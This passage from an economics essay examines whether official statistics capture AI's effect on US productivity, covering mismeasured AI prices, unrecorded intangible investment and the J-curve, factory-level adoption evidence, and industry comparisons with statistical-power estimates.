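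Imported chips affect the total differently. An error in the price of a foreign server affects investment and imports about equally, so GDP and labor productivity come out about right. Capital does not, because the buyer has more computing power than the accounts show. In general, if true investment grows $q$ points a year faster than measured, Byrne and colleagues show that true TFP growth eventually differs from measured TFP growth by

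$$(s_I - s_K)\,q$$

Here $s_I$ is investment's share of output and $s_K$ is capital's share of income. Since $s_K$ is larger, correcting the error lowers estimated TFP growth. For imported equipment, the output term is zero, so only the subtracted term remains.

Byrne and colleagues' price index for servers fell 10 percentage points a year faster than the official one. If the same gap applies now and imported AI servers account for 5% of capital income (both assumptions), then with a capital share of 0.4 the national accounts overstate TFP growth by 0.4 × 0.05 × 10, or 0.2 percentage points a year. Counting this hardware fully would therefore lower the already weak TFP figures.

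Statisticians don't yet know how much firms spend on AI. Coyle and Poquiz complain that business surveys ask whether a company uses AI but not how much it spends, and that AI purchases are counted as general software. The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for GDP, makes AI a separate type of software, but countries will take several years to adopt it. In the Technology Policy Institute interview *Beyond GDP, with Diane Coyle on Two Think Minimum*, Coyle called the change "very incremental". Brookings proposes a faster substitute, an index of AI use built from the number of tokens that providers process. Such an index would help show where AI has spread, but unless it also adjusted for better tokens, it would miss improvements in quality, as a matched-model price index does.

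### How much growth AI prices could hide

The growth missed each year because of AI prices is roughly

$$b_{AI} = s_{AI} \times e$$

where $s_{AI}$ is AI's share of final spending and $e$ is the annual error in its price trend. Final spending includes consumers' subscriptions and sales to foreign customers, and leaves out AI that American firms use up in making something else. If statisticians use matched models, Zhu's estimates give an error of 44 points a year in logarithms, the difference between 51 and 7. His other estimates give errors from 27 to 82. Nobody has a comparable index for consumer subscriptions, so applying these errors to them is an assumption, and so are the shares of business output below.

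| AI's share of final spending (assumed) | Error of 27 points | Error of 44 points | Error of 82 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% ($24 billion) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.25% ($60 billion) | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 1% ($240 billion) | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.82 |

The middle row is probably closest to the present, which suggests the statistics missed about 0.1 points of growth in 2025. For the first half of 2026, when Zhu's index was flat, the figure could be close to zero. Adding the earlier guesses for software and free chatbots brings the total to perhaps a quarter of a point in a year like 2025. That total does not subtract what the statistics were already missing in the products that AI replaced.

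In his essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson puts the pickup in labor productivity growth at 0.7 percentage points a year. Another quarter of a point would be a worthwhile addition, but it would not turn the latest utilization-adjusted TFP figure of -0.4% positive. The uncertainty in the utilization estimate is also several times larger than that quarter point.

The most important number to track is AI's share of business output, because it can grow quickly. Carollo and colleagues find that companies producing AI models already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's sales. If the 44-point error persisted, the statistics would miss half a percentage point of growth a year once final sales of AI reached about 1.1% of business output, or roughly $270 billion.

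## Counting investment that the accounts leave out: intangibles and the productivity J-curve

The statistics also leave out some of what companies build for their own later use, such as a trained staff or a redesigned workflow, and this omission causes the productivity J-curve.

### What already counts as investment

The economists Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel drew up the list of intangible investments that most researchers use.

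| Type | Examples | Investment in US accounts? |
|---|---|---|
| Computerized information | Software | Yes, since 1999 |
| Innovative property | Scientific research, films, music, books | Yes, since 2013 |
| Innovative property | Product design, new financial products | Mostly not |
| Economic competencies | Brands, staff training, process redesign, organization | No |

Corrado, Hulten and Sichel estimated in 2009 that US data left out about $800 billion of intangible investment in 2003, roughly 7% of GDP. Part of that was research, which statisticians have since added to GDP.

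In his essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson gives an example of the last row. A company pays a team to redesign the organization around AI. If the same people had put up an office building, statisticians would have added the building to output, but they add nothing for the redesign.

Statisticians count most of the cost of developing an AI model as investment. An AI laboratory's staff produce software or research, so their pay is included, and in principle so is the computing they rent to train a model. This work is valued at cost because the laboratory doesn't sell the model itself. A model that cost $1 billion to build therefore adds about $1 billion to GDP, even if it turns out to be worth ten times that or nothing.

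The larger gap is in firms that use AI. When an insurer trains its claims staff to use a chatbot, rewrites its procedures and abandons two failed pilots, the accounts count none of that effort as investment.

### How the J-curve arises

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, built a model of what this omission does to TFP. Let $N$ be unrecorded investment in a year, $S$ the stock of unrecorded assets it has built up, and $R$ what a unit of that stock would cost to rent for a year. True output is then $Y + N$, and the true inputs include $S$. The error in measured TFP growth is roughly

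$$g_A^{\text{true}} - g_A^{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{N}{Y}\,g_N - \frac{R\,S}{Y}\,g_S$$

The first term is the growth of output that statisticians miss, and the second is the growth of an input that they miss. When a technology is new, firms increase their preparations quickly and have little stock, so measured growth is too low. Later the preparations level off while the stock is large and perhaps still growing, so measured growth is too high. (The formula leaves out a smaller correction, because unrecorded assets also distort the measured capital share $\alpha$. With that correction, the error is zero when everything grows at the same rate.)

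Suppose a company makes $100 million of goods a year, with the same staff and equipment throughout. It redesigns its work around AI over four years, diverting staff time worth $2 million in the first year, $4 million in each of the next two, and $2 million in the fourth. The new process doesn't wear out, and each year it adds output worth 10% of what the company has spent on it so far.

| Year | Unrecorded investment, $ million | Recorded output, $ million | True output, $ million | Recorded growth of labor productivity and TFP, % | True labor productivity growth, % | True TFP growth, % |
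|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | | | |
| 1 | 2 | 98.0 | 100.0 | -2.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 96.2 | 100.2 | -1.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 96.6 | 100.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 99.0 | 101.0 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 101.2 | 101.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 101.2 | 101.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

Recorded labor productivity and raw TFP grow at the same rate here because hours and recorded capital are constant. Utilization-adjusted TFP also grows at that rate, as long as hours per worker stay the same.

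True TFP never grows because the company earns only a normal 10% return on what it spent. If the redesign had returned 20%, the extra would have been a real gain in TFP. By year 6, recorded TFP is still 1.2% above its starting point because the accounts treat the return on unrecorded capital as greater efficiency.

Missing capital causes errors in TFP but not in labor productivity, which divides output by hours alone. Recorded labor productivity growth is too low only while unrecorded investment is rising as a share of output, and too high only while that share is falling. In year 3, when investment is level, recorded labor productivity growth is correct but TFP growth is already overstated.

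The J-curve can't explain most of the current disagreement between the measures, because early on it lowers all three growth rates by nearly the same amount. The San Francisco Fed's figures for labor productivity and adjusted TFP in the year to mid-2026 differ by 2.4 points.

Overtime is a partial exception. Suppose staff across the economy do the redesign in extra hours, so that recorded output holds steady while the workweek lengthens by 0.2%, or about four minutes. Labor productivity growth falls by 0.2 points and raw TFP growth by about 0.1. The utilization adjustment, which roughly treats each 1% rise in hours per worker as a 1.5% rise in utilization, subtracts another 0.3 points. Adjusted TFP growth therefore falls by about 0.4 points, as much as the whole reported decline. Nobody has measured whether this is happening.

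### How much preparation it would take

The error depends on the growth of unrecorded investment, so hiding a weak or strong trend for long takes a great deal of such investment. For recorded labor productivity growth to be half a percentage point too low in one year, unrecorded investment has to rise that year by 0.5% of output, or $120 billion if business output is $24 trillion. That is equivalent to each worker spending about ten more minutes a week on it than the year before. Hiding another half point the next year would take another ten minutes.

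In the 2018 working-paper version of their J-curve study, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson tried a similar calculation for AI. American GDP grew 2.72% a year in 2000–2007 and 2.17% in 2010–2017, a difference worth $107 billion in 2017. Companies were visibly spending $26 billion to $39 billion on AI, so to account for the gap they would have needed to put between $2.70 and $4.10 into unrecorded preparation for each visible dollar. The economists thought this was not implausible for 2017, though they doubted that AI explained much of the shortfall in earlier years. The $107 billion covers only one year's missing growth. Explaining the same half-point shortfall every year from 2010 on would have required unrecorded investment of more than $700 billion a year by 2017.

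Today the visible spending is far larger, but much of it goes into data centers, and the preparation that matters happens in the firms that use them. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. If one worker in ten spent an hour a week more on training and redesign than the year before, the average increase across all workers would be six minutes a week, and recorded growth would be about 0.3 points too low. An effect of that size could last a year or two, but it would last a decade only if those workers, or others joining them, added the same amount of time every year.

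### Inferring hidden assets from share prices

No statistical agency surveys the value of a redesigned workflow, so Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used stock market values instead. If a firm buys computers for $10 million and spends another $20 million training people to use them, its balance sheet includes only the $10 million. But if investors expect the training to pay off, they value the firm at about $30 million. Across thousands of such firms, each dollar of computers on the balance sheet would correspond to about three dollars of market value.

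The working paper estimated such a multiplier for research, using data on American public companies from 1961 to 2017:

$$V_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Assets}_{it} + \beta_2\,\text{R\&D}_{it} + \text{fixed effects} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$V$ is the firm's market value, and the fixed effects absorb differences between industries, years or firms. The coefficient on ordinary assets was close to 1, as expected if investors value those assets at roughly their cost. The coefficient on research was between 1.9 and 3.0, depending on the controls.

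With a multiplier $m$, the error in TFP growth for one type of asset becomes

$$(m-1)\,\frac{I}{Y}\,(g_I - g_K)$$

where $I$ is recorded investment in the asset, $g_I$ is its growth and $g_K$ is the growth of capital. A large multiplier produces no error if investment grows only as fast as capital. Research is the example. Its hidden assets are large, but companies have increased research spending so steadily for decades that the missing output and the missing input nearly cancel.

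The economists had no comparable firm-level data for software and hardware, so they assumed a multiplier of 10. They were guided by a 2002 study that found about $12 of market value per dollar of computer capital, with a standard error of $4.

| Asset | Multiplier | True TFP level relative to official | Error in official TFP growth, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1.9 to 3.0, estimated | Almost the same | Negligible |
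| Software | 10, assumed | 18.2% higher | 0.86 points too low (end of year) |
| Computer hardware | 10, assumed | 4.4% higher | About 0.2 points too high |

Hardware had reached the later part of the curve because investment in it slowed after the dot-com crash, while software investment kept accelerating. These are the working paper's numbers. In the published version, TFP adjusted for both software and hardware is 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017.

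### Why this doesn't explain the slowdown after 2004

Most of the 15.9% gap already existed in 2004. The gap widened by 4.6 points over the next 13 years, or about 0.35 points a year. Measured TFP grew 1.23 points a year more slowly in 2005–2017 than in 1995–2004, so even if the gap had not widened at all in the earlier period, the 0.35 points would explain little more than a quarter of the slowdown.

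Unmeasured intangibles explain none of the productivity slowdown, because the measurement error was larger during the boom. In the working paper, which also includes research, adjusting for them raises annual TFP growth from 1.63% to 2.53% in 1995–2004 and from 0.40% to 0.85% in 2005–2017, so the slowdown grows from 1.23 to 1.68 percentage points. This assumes the multiplier stayed constant. A higher one in recent years would shrink the slowdown, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered no evidence of a rise.

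The size of these corrections depends heavily on using share prices. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf's allowance for intangibles, based on what firms spent, added only about 0.1 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth in 1995–2004 and nothing after that. Part of the difference is legitimate, since output lost while a company reorganizes is never recorded as spending. But a multiplier of 10 is hard to reconcile with the size of the economy. If software investment was about 2% of GDP in 2017 (a round figure), that multiplier implies unrecorded investment of 18% of GDP, well over twice the share Corrado, Hulten and Sichel found for all the missing categories in 2003. That is equivalent to about six hours of every worker's week.

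### Monopoly profits and optimism

A company's market value can exceed its recorded assets because it has trained its people well, or because it can charge high prices and investors expect it to keep doing so. The regression can't separate these two causes. Nicolas Crouzet and Janice Eberly, economists at Northwestern University, found that the growth in intangible assets was concentrated among industry leaders, whose market shares rose at the same time. They linked intangibles to both higher productivity and greater market power. The link to productivity was strongest in consumer industries, and the link to market power was strongest in healthcare.

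A dominant firm's profits are often partly a return on hidden investment, because its position often rests on good software and organization. But those profits are weaker evidence of higher productivity, because a company that uses its software to raise prices earns a return without producing more. The J-curve adjustment is proportional to $m-1$, so if half of the excess market value came from pricing power, the adjustment would be half as large, falling from 0.35 points a year to less than 0.2.

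Share prices also move with investors' moods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' yearly estimates of the research multiplier varied a lot with the overall market, faster than firms can gain or lose organizational know-how. Averaging over five decades removes some of this variation. A similar estimate for AI would use only a few years of prices, nearly all from a period of great excitement about AI, so the multiplier would probably come out too high.

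### A delay with no fixed length

Like the general-purpose view it builds on, the J-curve can be used to explain away almost any weak productivity figure. The historical examples in the 2018 paper don't narrow the expected wait much, since they range from a generation for electricity to half a century of stagnant wages during Britain's industrial revolution. In August 2026 Syverson wrote that, for earlier technologies, the period in which productivity growth is understated could last well over a decade. He also wrote that slow measured growth alongside broad use of AI would not show that AI was having no effect, and that it is too early to know with much precision where AI is on the curve.

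Researchers can apply the J-curve label too loosely. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) compares American banks' returns before and after they first mentioned generative AI in regulatory filings. Return on assets, relative to comparison banks, was drifting down before the first mention, stood at about -0.10% in the quarter before, and jumped to +0.30% in the quarter of the mention. The paper interprets this as a J-curve, on the view that the banks were paying for preparation beforehand. In the J-curve model, though, gains arrive gradually as the new assets come into use. A jump of 0.4 percentage points in a single quarter looks more like banks choosing to talk about AI when business was improving.

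### Factories that adopted AI before ChatGPT

The best firm-level evidence comes from a mandatory survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants, which the US Census Bureau conducted with a group of economists. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8% of the plants used any AI in 2021, most of them only a little. The survey predates ChatGPT, and the AI it covered was predictive, such as cameras that spot defects or software that forecasts when a machine will fail.

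In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the productivity of plants that used AI more and less. With few controls, heavier users looked more productive, but they were also larger and better equipped. When the researchers held size, industry, other technology, management practices and capital constant, a plant one standard deviation higher on their AI index had 1.33% lower total factor productivity (TFP).

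Plants choose whether to adopt AI, so the economists also looked for a factor that led some plants to use it for reasons unrelated to their performance. They used plant managers' answers about obstacles to using AI. Plants whose managers didn't name a lack of AI expertise used more AI. From that variation, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use cut TFP by about 44% and profits by about $11 million, close to an average plant's entire profit.

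The 44% is not a typical effect, because it applies to the roughly 3% of plants whose decision depended on expertise, and these plants were much less digitized than average. Bad management is another possible explanation, since a badly run plant may not realize that it lacks expertise. Some of the paper's checks are evidence against this. Among small-batch workshops and single-plant firms, the answer predicted neither AI use nor productivity, though poor managers presumably work there too. Still, the phrase "causal evidence" of J-curve returns appeared on the Census Bureau's page for an earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* but is no longer in the December 2025 abstract.

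The third comparison covers about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, on the assumption that hardly any used AI in 2012. TFP fell by around 2% for each standard deviation of AI adoption, relative to other firms. Between 2017 and 2021, the adopters that survived grew faster in sales, employment and labor productivity. Some of that advantage may come from counting only survivors, since the adopters that AI hurt most could have closed.

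This is the dip and recovery that the J-curve predicts, but McElheran and colleagues attribute the dip mainly to real losses. After adopting AI, plants held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people. Older plants also dropped practices that had worked, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor staff, and dropping them accounts for about half of these plants' TFP loss. Plants under 25 years old lost much less or nothing.

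The two mechanisms have opposite implications for reading national figures. If a company is building something that statisticians don't count, its true productivity is higher than the recorded figure. If it is disrupting a production line that used to run well, the recorded figure is right and productivity has fallen, though it may recover. Brynjolfsson's model blurs this distinction because it treats output lost during a reorganization as part of the investment. That makes sense when a line stops for a week so that people can learn a new system, but less sense when a plant loses a useful skill.

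The losses are small nationally either way. If manufacturing is 15% of business output and every plant moved up the AI index by one standard deviation, a one-time loss of 1.33% in manufacturing would lower national TFP by 0.2%. It is unknown whether generative AI disrupts offices as much as predictive AI disrupted factories. A chatbot is easier to install than a machine-vision system, which would make the dip shallower but may also lead firms to put off reorganizing.

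### What would count against a J-curve for AI

The formula leaves less room to extend the delay than the historical examples suggest, because recorded TFP growth is understated only while unrecorded investment is growing quickly. In the worked example, recorded TFP growth was already too high in the year that investment stopped rising. A forecaster should therefore measure the delay from when firms' spending on AI preparation levels off, not from ChatGPT's release. If that spending has been flat for four or five years and recorded TFP still hasn't picked up, firms probably built little of lasting value.

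Surveys could also detect unrecorded investment, because companies know roughly how many hours their staff spend in training and how many people work on redesigning processes. If training and redesign took only a minute or two a week per worker, with no increase from year to year, there would be no hidden output to add back.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues proposed another test, based on share prices. If each dollar of AI spending adds no more than a dollar to a company's market value, the spending isn't creating intangible assets, and AI at that point would not qualify as a general-purpose technology. Because share prices can reflect a lot of optimism, a gain of about a dollar would be stronger evidence against a J-curve than a much larger gain would be for one.

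In the Census data, manufacturers that had adopted AI by 2017 grew faster than others over the following four years. On that schedule, companies that began using generative AI seriously in 2023 should be pulling ahead of similar companies by about 2027. If they aren't, the J-curve becomes a much less convincing explanation for weak national figures.

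## Looking for AI by industry and by date

If AI caused the recent pickup in productivity, growth should have sped up after AI came into use, especially in the industries that use it most. The timing is evidence against AI as the original cause. Comparisons across industries give conflicting results, largely because they are too noisy to detect an AI effect of plausible size.

### The dates

Syverson dates the start of the pickup to mid-2022, and Li measures it from the first quarter of 2023. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, a February 2026 Kansas City Fed bulletin, Çakır Melek and Miller begin their "gen-AI era" in the third quarter of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out.

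Few companies used AI then. Highfill and Samuels, economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, put the share at 5.2% in 2022, including companies that had only tested it. If those companies were larger than average and accounted for a tenth of all hours worked, AI would have had to raise their output per hour by 10% in 2023 to add one point to national productivity growth that year. So Carollo and colleagues are probably right that the pickup mostly predates generative AI.

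That leaves open what is happening now. In his essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson writes that AI may be starting to contribute even if something else began the pickup, and that this becomes more plausible the longer the pickup lasts. The second point is only partly right. A long pickup makes one-time causes less likely, but it doesn't help distinguish AI from other lasting causes, such as an increase in new businesses.

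If AI had begun to add to whatever raised productivity growth earlier, growth should have risen again. Labor productivity grew 2.0% in 2023, 3.2% in 2024, 2.3% in 2025 and 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, with no sign of a second lasting increase. But if quarterly growth is as noisy as it was in 2013–2019, a single year's average has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. Those figures could easily hide a half-point contribution from AI, which is why economists turn to industry data.

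### What the industry studies compared

Most of the studies measure AI use with the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks companies whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Some compare it with an industry's own productivity growth rate, and others with the industry's contribution to national growth, which is the growth rate multiplied by the industry's share of the economy. An industry that makes up 2% of the economy and whose productivity grows by 10% contributes 0.2 percentage points, the same as an industry that makes up 20% of the economy and whose productivity grows by 1%.

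| Study | Measure of AI use | Period and baseline | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Çakır Melek and Miller | Share of firms using AI | Late 2023 to mid-2025, no baseline | Labor productivity growth rate | Positive and significant; AI use accounts for 19% of the variation |
| Çakır Melek and Miller | Same | Same period against 2010–19 | Contribution | Almost no link (3%) |
| Li | Share of firms using AI | 2024–25 against 2006–19 | Contribution | No link overall |
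| Syverson, Economic Innovation Group | Share of firms using AI in 2025, weighted by employment | 2019–25 against 2007–19 | Contribution | Positive, could be chance; stronger without retail |
| Highfill and Samuels | Top quarter of sectors by AI use in 2022 | 2022–23 against 1998–2021 | Growth rates of TFP and labor productivity | TFP growth 2.1 points a year higher |
| Luck, CSIS | Six measures of exposure to AI | After 2022, with productivity data to 2024 | Slowdown in hours; productivity acceleration | No link |

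### The link with growth rates

In the Kansas City data, an industry with 10 percentage points more firms using AI grew about 2 points a year faster. But this comparison covers only one period. Output per worker in the information sector (publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing) has risen by an average of 7.68% a year since 2010, according to the FRED Blog, so the industries that use more AI now were probably already growing faster in 2015.

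The fitted line also predicts that an industry in which no firm used AI would have grown 0.8% a year, less than the whole economy's 1.2% growth in the 2010s. If AI use caused the difference between industries, AI would account for more than the entire pickup, which is odd because most firms didn't use it at the time. Çakır Melek and Miller call the link suggestive and point out that causality can run both ways.

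Highfill and Samuels do have a baseline. They take the change in growth in AI-intensive industries and subtract the change in all the others, a method called difference-in-differences. Their averages show where the result comes from:

| Average growth, % a year | 1998–2021 | 2022–23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, AI-intensive industries | 0.75 | 2.01 | +1.26 |
| TFP, other industries | 0.47 | -0.41 | -0.88 |
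| Labor productivity, AI-intensive industries | 2.91 | 2.99 | +0.08 |
| Labor productivity, other industries | 1.24 | 0.02 | -1.22 |

The estimated effect is 2.1 points for TFP and 1.3 points for labor productivity. Nearly all of the labor productivity effect comes from a slump in the other industries, since the AI-intensive ones grew no faster than before. The slump may have had more to do with the end of the pandemic than with AI. The TFP result is better evidence of an AI effect, because more than half of it reflects faster growth in the AI-intensive industries.

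The result is fragile, though. When the two economists ranked sectors by AI use in 2018 instead of 2022, finance replaced education in the AI-intensive group and the other four sectors stayed the same. The TFP estimate fell from 2.1 points (standard error 0.6) to 0.9 points (standard error 1.0). Most of 2022 also came before ChatGPT's release, so half of the "after" period contains almost no generative AI.

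### Contributions and the retail outlier

The link mostly disappears when economists look at each industry's contribution to national growth. Li finds that AI use is highest in professional services, information, finance and education, but of these, only professional services has raised its contribution. Çakır Melek and Miller find that manufacturing's contribution has risen more than information's, even though fewer manufacturers report using AI.

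Syverson's chart slopes upward, but too weakly for him to rule out chance. Much of the weakness comes from retail, where AI use is low but productivity growth sped up a lot. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles and is much less likely to be due to chance. He admits that dropping retail puts him on "thin statistical ice".

Retail is erratic. Its TFP grew 6.0% in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 1. Total factor productivity and related data, 2024* (2025), and fell 2.3% in 2025. But removing the worst-fitting point after seeing the chart usually strengthens a correlation, and the case for AI also depends heavily on one sector. National TFP growth contributed 0.3 points more to output growth in 2019–24 than in 2007–19, and professional and technical services supplied 0.2 of that, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for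 Major Industries* (2025). A skeptic could drop that sector with as much justification as Syverson has for dropping retail. The Kansas City economists trace the sector's labor productivity gains mainly to computer systems design and miscellaneous professional services. Computer systems design firms sell software and AI tools as well as use them, so their gains may partly reflect demand for AI.

The pickup is narrow. Çakır Melek and Miller added up industries' contributions from lowest to highest, and the running total stayed below zero until they had included about 64% of the economy. That would fit a technology that has reached only its early adopters, but a few industries having good years for unrelated reasons would produce the same pattern.

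An industry's contribution to growth also depends on how it is weighted. Çakır Melek and Miller weight industries by share of value added, and Syverson by share of hours worked. Output per worker in the information sector grew 13.7% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, and the sector has 1.8% of employment. Weighted by employment, it contributed about 0.25 percentage points to national growth. Weighted by value added, it contributed about 0.8 points if it produces 6% of value added (an assumed figure). The sector that looks most like an AI success therefore counts about three times as much in a chart weighted by value added as in one weighted by employment.

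### The information sector

The 13.7% is well above the sector's average since 2010 and far above the 2.17% for the whole economy. The St. Louis Fed economists who reported the figure see possible early signs of AI-driven gains, and it is the most striking industry evidence. But it covers only one year, and the sector includes the data centers that run AI and the publishers that sell it as software, so the figure doesn't separate gains from using AI from gains from producing it.

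*Table 4. Sources of labor productivity, 2025* (2026), a newer official breakdown that the Bureau of Labor Statistics released on November 20, shows that the information sector's labor productivity grew 7.6% in 2025. The largest contribution, 2.7 points, came from investment that raised capital per hour. More purchased services per hour contributed 2.4 points, and TFP, which measures getting more out of the same inputs, contributed 1.9, a quarter of the growth. The bureau counts purchased services as an input, while the St. Louis Fed subtracts them from output, so the two growth rates aren't directly comparable.

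### The test of hoarded labor

Luck's analysis for CSIS is the only one that tests a rival explanation, labor hoarding, on the same industries. His measure of surplus staff kept through 2021 predicts which industries' hours later slowed, but none of his six AI measures does. This holds when he includes the hoarding measure and each AI measure in the same regression. None of the six predicts which industries' productivity sped up through 2024 either. One of them is based on about two million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so it reflects what people use AI for rather than what AI might be able to do.

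The comparison favors the hoarding measure because, unlike measures of AI exposure, it partly overlaps with the outcome, an industry's later hours. If a survey overcounts an industry's hours in 2021, the industry appears to have kept too many workers, and its hours appear to slow when the count returns to normal. A temporary rise in demand has the same effect. A delivery company that hired for the lockdowns and later shrank would look like a hoarder even if its staff had never been idle.

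The hoarding result is also about hours, so it can explain the national pickup only if the industries that kept surplus staff also had faster productivity growth than the others. Luck's finding makes a one-time adjustment plausible, but it isn't strong evidence that the adjustment explains most of the pickup.

### The first results for 2025

The November release is the first full set of industry TFP figures for a year of large AI investment. Syverson lists information, finance and professional services as the sectors with the highest AI use, and mining, construction, and accommodation and food services as the lowest.

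| TFP growth, % | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Finance and insurance | -0.8 | 1.3 |
| Professional and technical services | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Mining | 0.9 | -0.4 |
| Construction | 1.2 | -1.0 |
| Accommodation and food services | 0.3 | -1.1 |

Growth improved from 2024 to 2025 in all three high-use sectors and worsened in all three low-use sectors. On a simple average, the high-use group went from 0.4 points behind the low-use group in 2024 to 2.5 points ahead in 2025. TFP rose in only 7 of the 19 industries in the table, including all three high-use sectors. This is the pattern we would expect if AI were raising productivity, and it is more encouraging than anything in the data through 2024.

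The 2.5-point gap could still be luck. Growth rates in 2025 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across the 19 industries, so the gap between the averages of two random groups of three has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The observed gap is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. An industry's growth in one year is also a poor predictor of its growth in the next. The correlation between industries' TFP growth in 2024 and in 2025 is about -0.1, though the 2024 figures come from the previous year's release and may have changed since.

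Some of the 2025 gains also don't fit an AI explanation. Wholesale trade had the fastest TFP growth, at 3.7%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity News Releases* page reports that labor productivity rose in 35 of 46 trade industries in 2025 but in only 15 of 30 selected service industries. The same page lists retail labor productivity growth of 2.9%, from a May release, while the November table has 0.5%. Different definitions or later revisions might explain the 2.4-point difference, but it is about as large as the gap that seems to favor AI. If the same three sectors lead again in the 2026 data, which should come out in late 2027, chance will be a much weaker explanation.

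### How large an effect 20 sectors could detect

Çakır Melek and Miller's fit of growth rates against AI use gives enough information to estimate how sensitive such a test is. With $n$ industries, the slope divided by its standard error is

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{R^2\,(n-2)}{1-R^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.19 \times 18}{0.81}} \approx 2.06$$

where $R^2$ is the share of variation that AI use accounts for and $n$ is assumed to be 20. The slope is 0.199 points of growth for each percentage point of firms using AI, so its standard error is about 0.097.

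If an industry's gain is proportional to its AI use, the national effect is the slope multiplied by the average share of firms using AI. With that share at 9%, a national effect of one point a year corresponds to a slope of 0.11, only a little more than one standard error. The table shows how often a test would find a statistically significant link for effects of different sizes.

| AI's true contribution to national growth, points a year | Slope it would produce | Chance of a significant result |
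|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.02 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 9% |
| 1.0 | 0.11 | 21% |
| 1.7 | 0.19 | 50% |
| 2.4 | 0.27 | 80% |

The effect in the first row is roughly Furman's guess at AI's contribution, and the test would detect it 5% of the time, which is also how often it would report a link if AI had no effect. Even if AI were responsible for the whole pickup of about one point, the test would miss the link four times out of five. The studies that find no link are therefore weak evidence against an AI effect. When such a small sample produces a significant result, the estimate is probably too large, because only large estimates reach significance.

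Luck writes that his null result can rule out AI effects large enough to move whole industries by 2024. That is reasonable for very large effects. His test uses different AI measures, so the table doesn't apply to it exactly, but his test could probably also have missed an effect of half a point a year.

Dividing the economy into 60 industries would lower the effect that has an even chance of detection from 1.7 points to about 1, if the noise stayed the same. But narrower industries are noisier, and AI use has to be known for each. Highfill and Samuels had productivity data for 61 industries but AI use for only 19 sectors, so their effective sample is closer to 19 than to 61. Using a longer period helps more reliably. Quadrupling its length would halve the effects in the table, provided that the noise in different years is unrelated.

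Wider use of AI doesn't by itself make the test more sensitive to a given national effect. If AI use doubles in every sector, the differences in use between sectors double too, but the same national gain then requires only half as much extra growth per unit of use. The test improves only if AI adds more to growth, or if some sectors adopt it much faster than others.

### Gains that land in the wrong industry

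The calculation assumes that surveys measure AI use accurately, but their measures are crude. A yes-or-no question counts a company where one person tries a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its claims department around AI. In the 2022 Census data that Highfill and Samuels used, 24.6% of companies didn't know whether they used AI. Random errors in reported use flatten the estimated slope. If half the variation in reported use between sectors is error, the estimated slope will on average be half the true one, and the smallest detectable effects in the table will double.

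Output is also hardest to measure in the industries where AI should matter most. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, report that American executives expect the largest gains in high-skill services and finance, mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than cost cutting. Price indexes for services often miss such improvements. The resulting figures can be unreliable. Labor productivity in education, for example, grew 11.3% in 2024 and 1.9% in 2025, and it is hard to believe that schools and colleges improved at anything like the 2024 rate.

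Even when the totals are correct, AI's gains can appear in the wrong industry. Suppose a law firm takes 1,000 hours on a case and bills $500 an hour. With AI it needs 800 hours, so its bill falls from $500,000 to $400,000. If the price index for legal work follows hourly rates, the firm's measured output and hours both fall by 20%, so its measured productivity doesn't change. The client gets the same work for $100,000 less, which raises its value added by that amount. A study that compares industries would find the gain in the client's industry rather than the law firm's, even if the client doesn't use AI.

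## Comparing the statistics with the size AI's effect could have

The lack of a visible effect in the statistics is stronger evidence against a large AI effect than against a small one. Utilization-adjusted TFP fell by 0.4% in the year to mid-2026. Suppose it would have grown 0.5% without AI, its average rate from 2005 to 2022, and that a single year's figure is typically off by 1.5 percentage points. If AI were adding two points a year, a figure of -0.4% would be about a fifth as likely as if AI were adding nothing, which is decent evidence against an effect that large. If AI were adding 0.1 points, the figure would be almost as likely as with no AI effect, so it is almost no evidence against an effect that small.

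### Adding up savings on tasks

Many economists estimate the size of the effect from a result that Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an efficient economy, when one activity becomes a little cheaper, TFP rises by the percentage saving multiplied by spending on that activity as a share of GDP. If bookkeeping costs 2% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.2% fewer resources. For AI, this gives

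$$\text{TFP gain} \approx E \times P \times C \times s_L$$

where $E$ is the share of GDP made up of tasks that AI could do or speed up, $P$ is the share of those tasks for which AI is worth its cost, and $C$ is the average saving in labor cost. The last term, $s_L$, is labor's share of the value of those tasks, because the saving applies only to wages.

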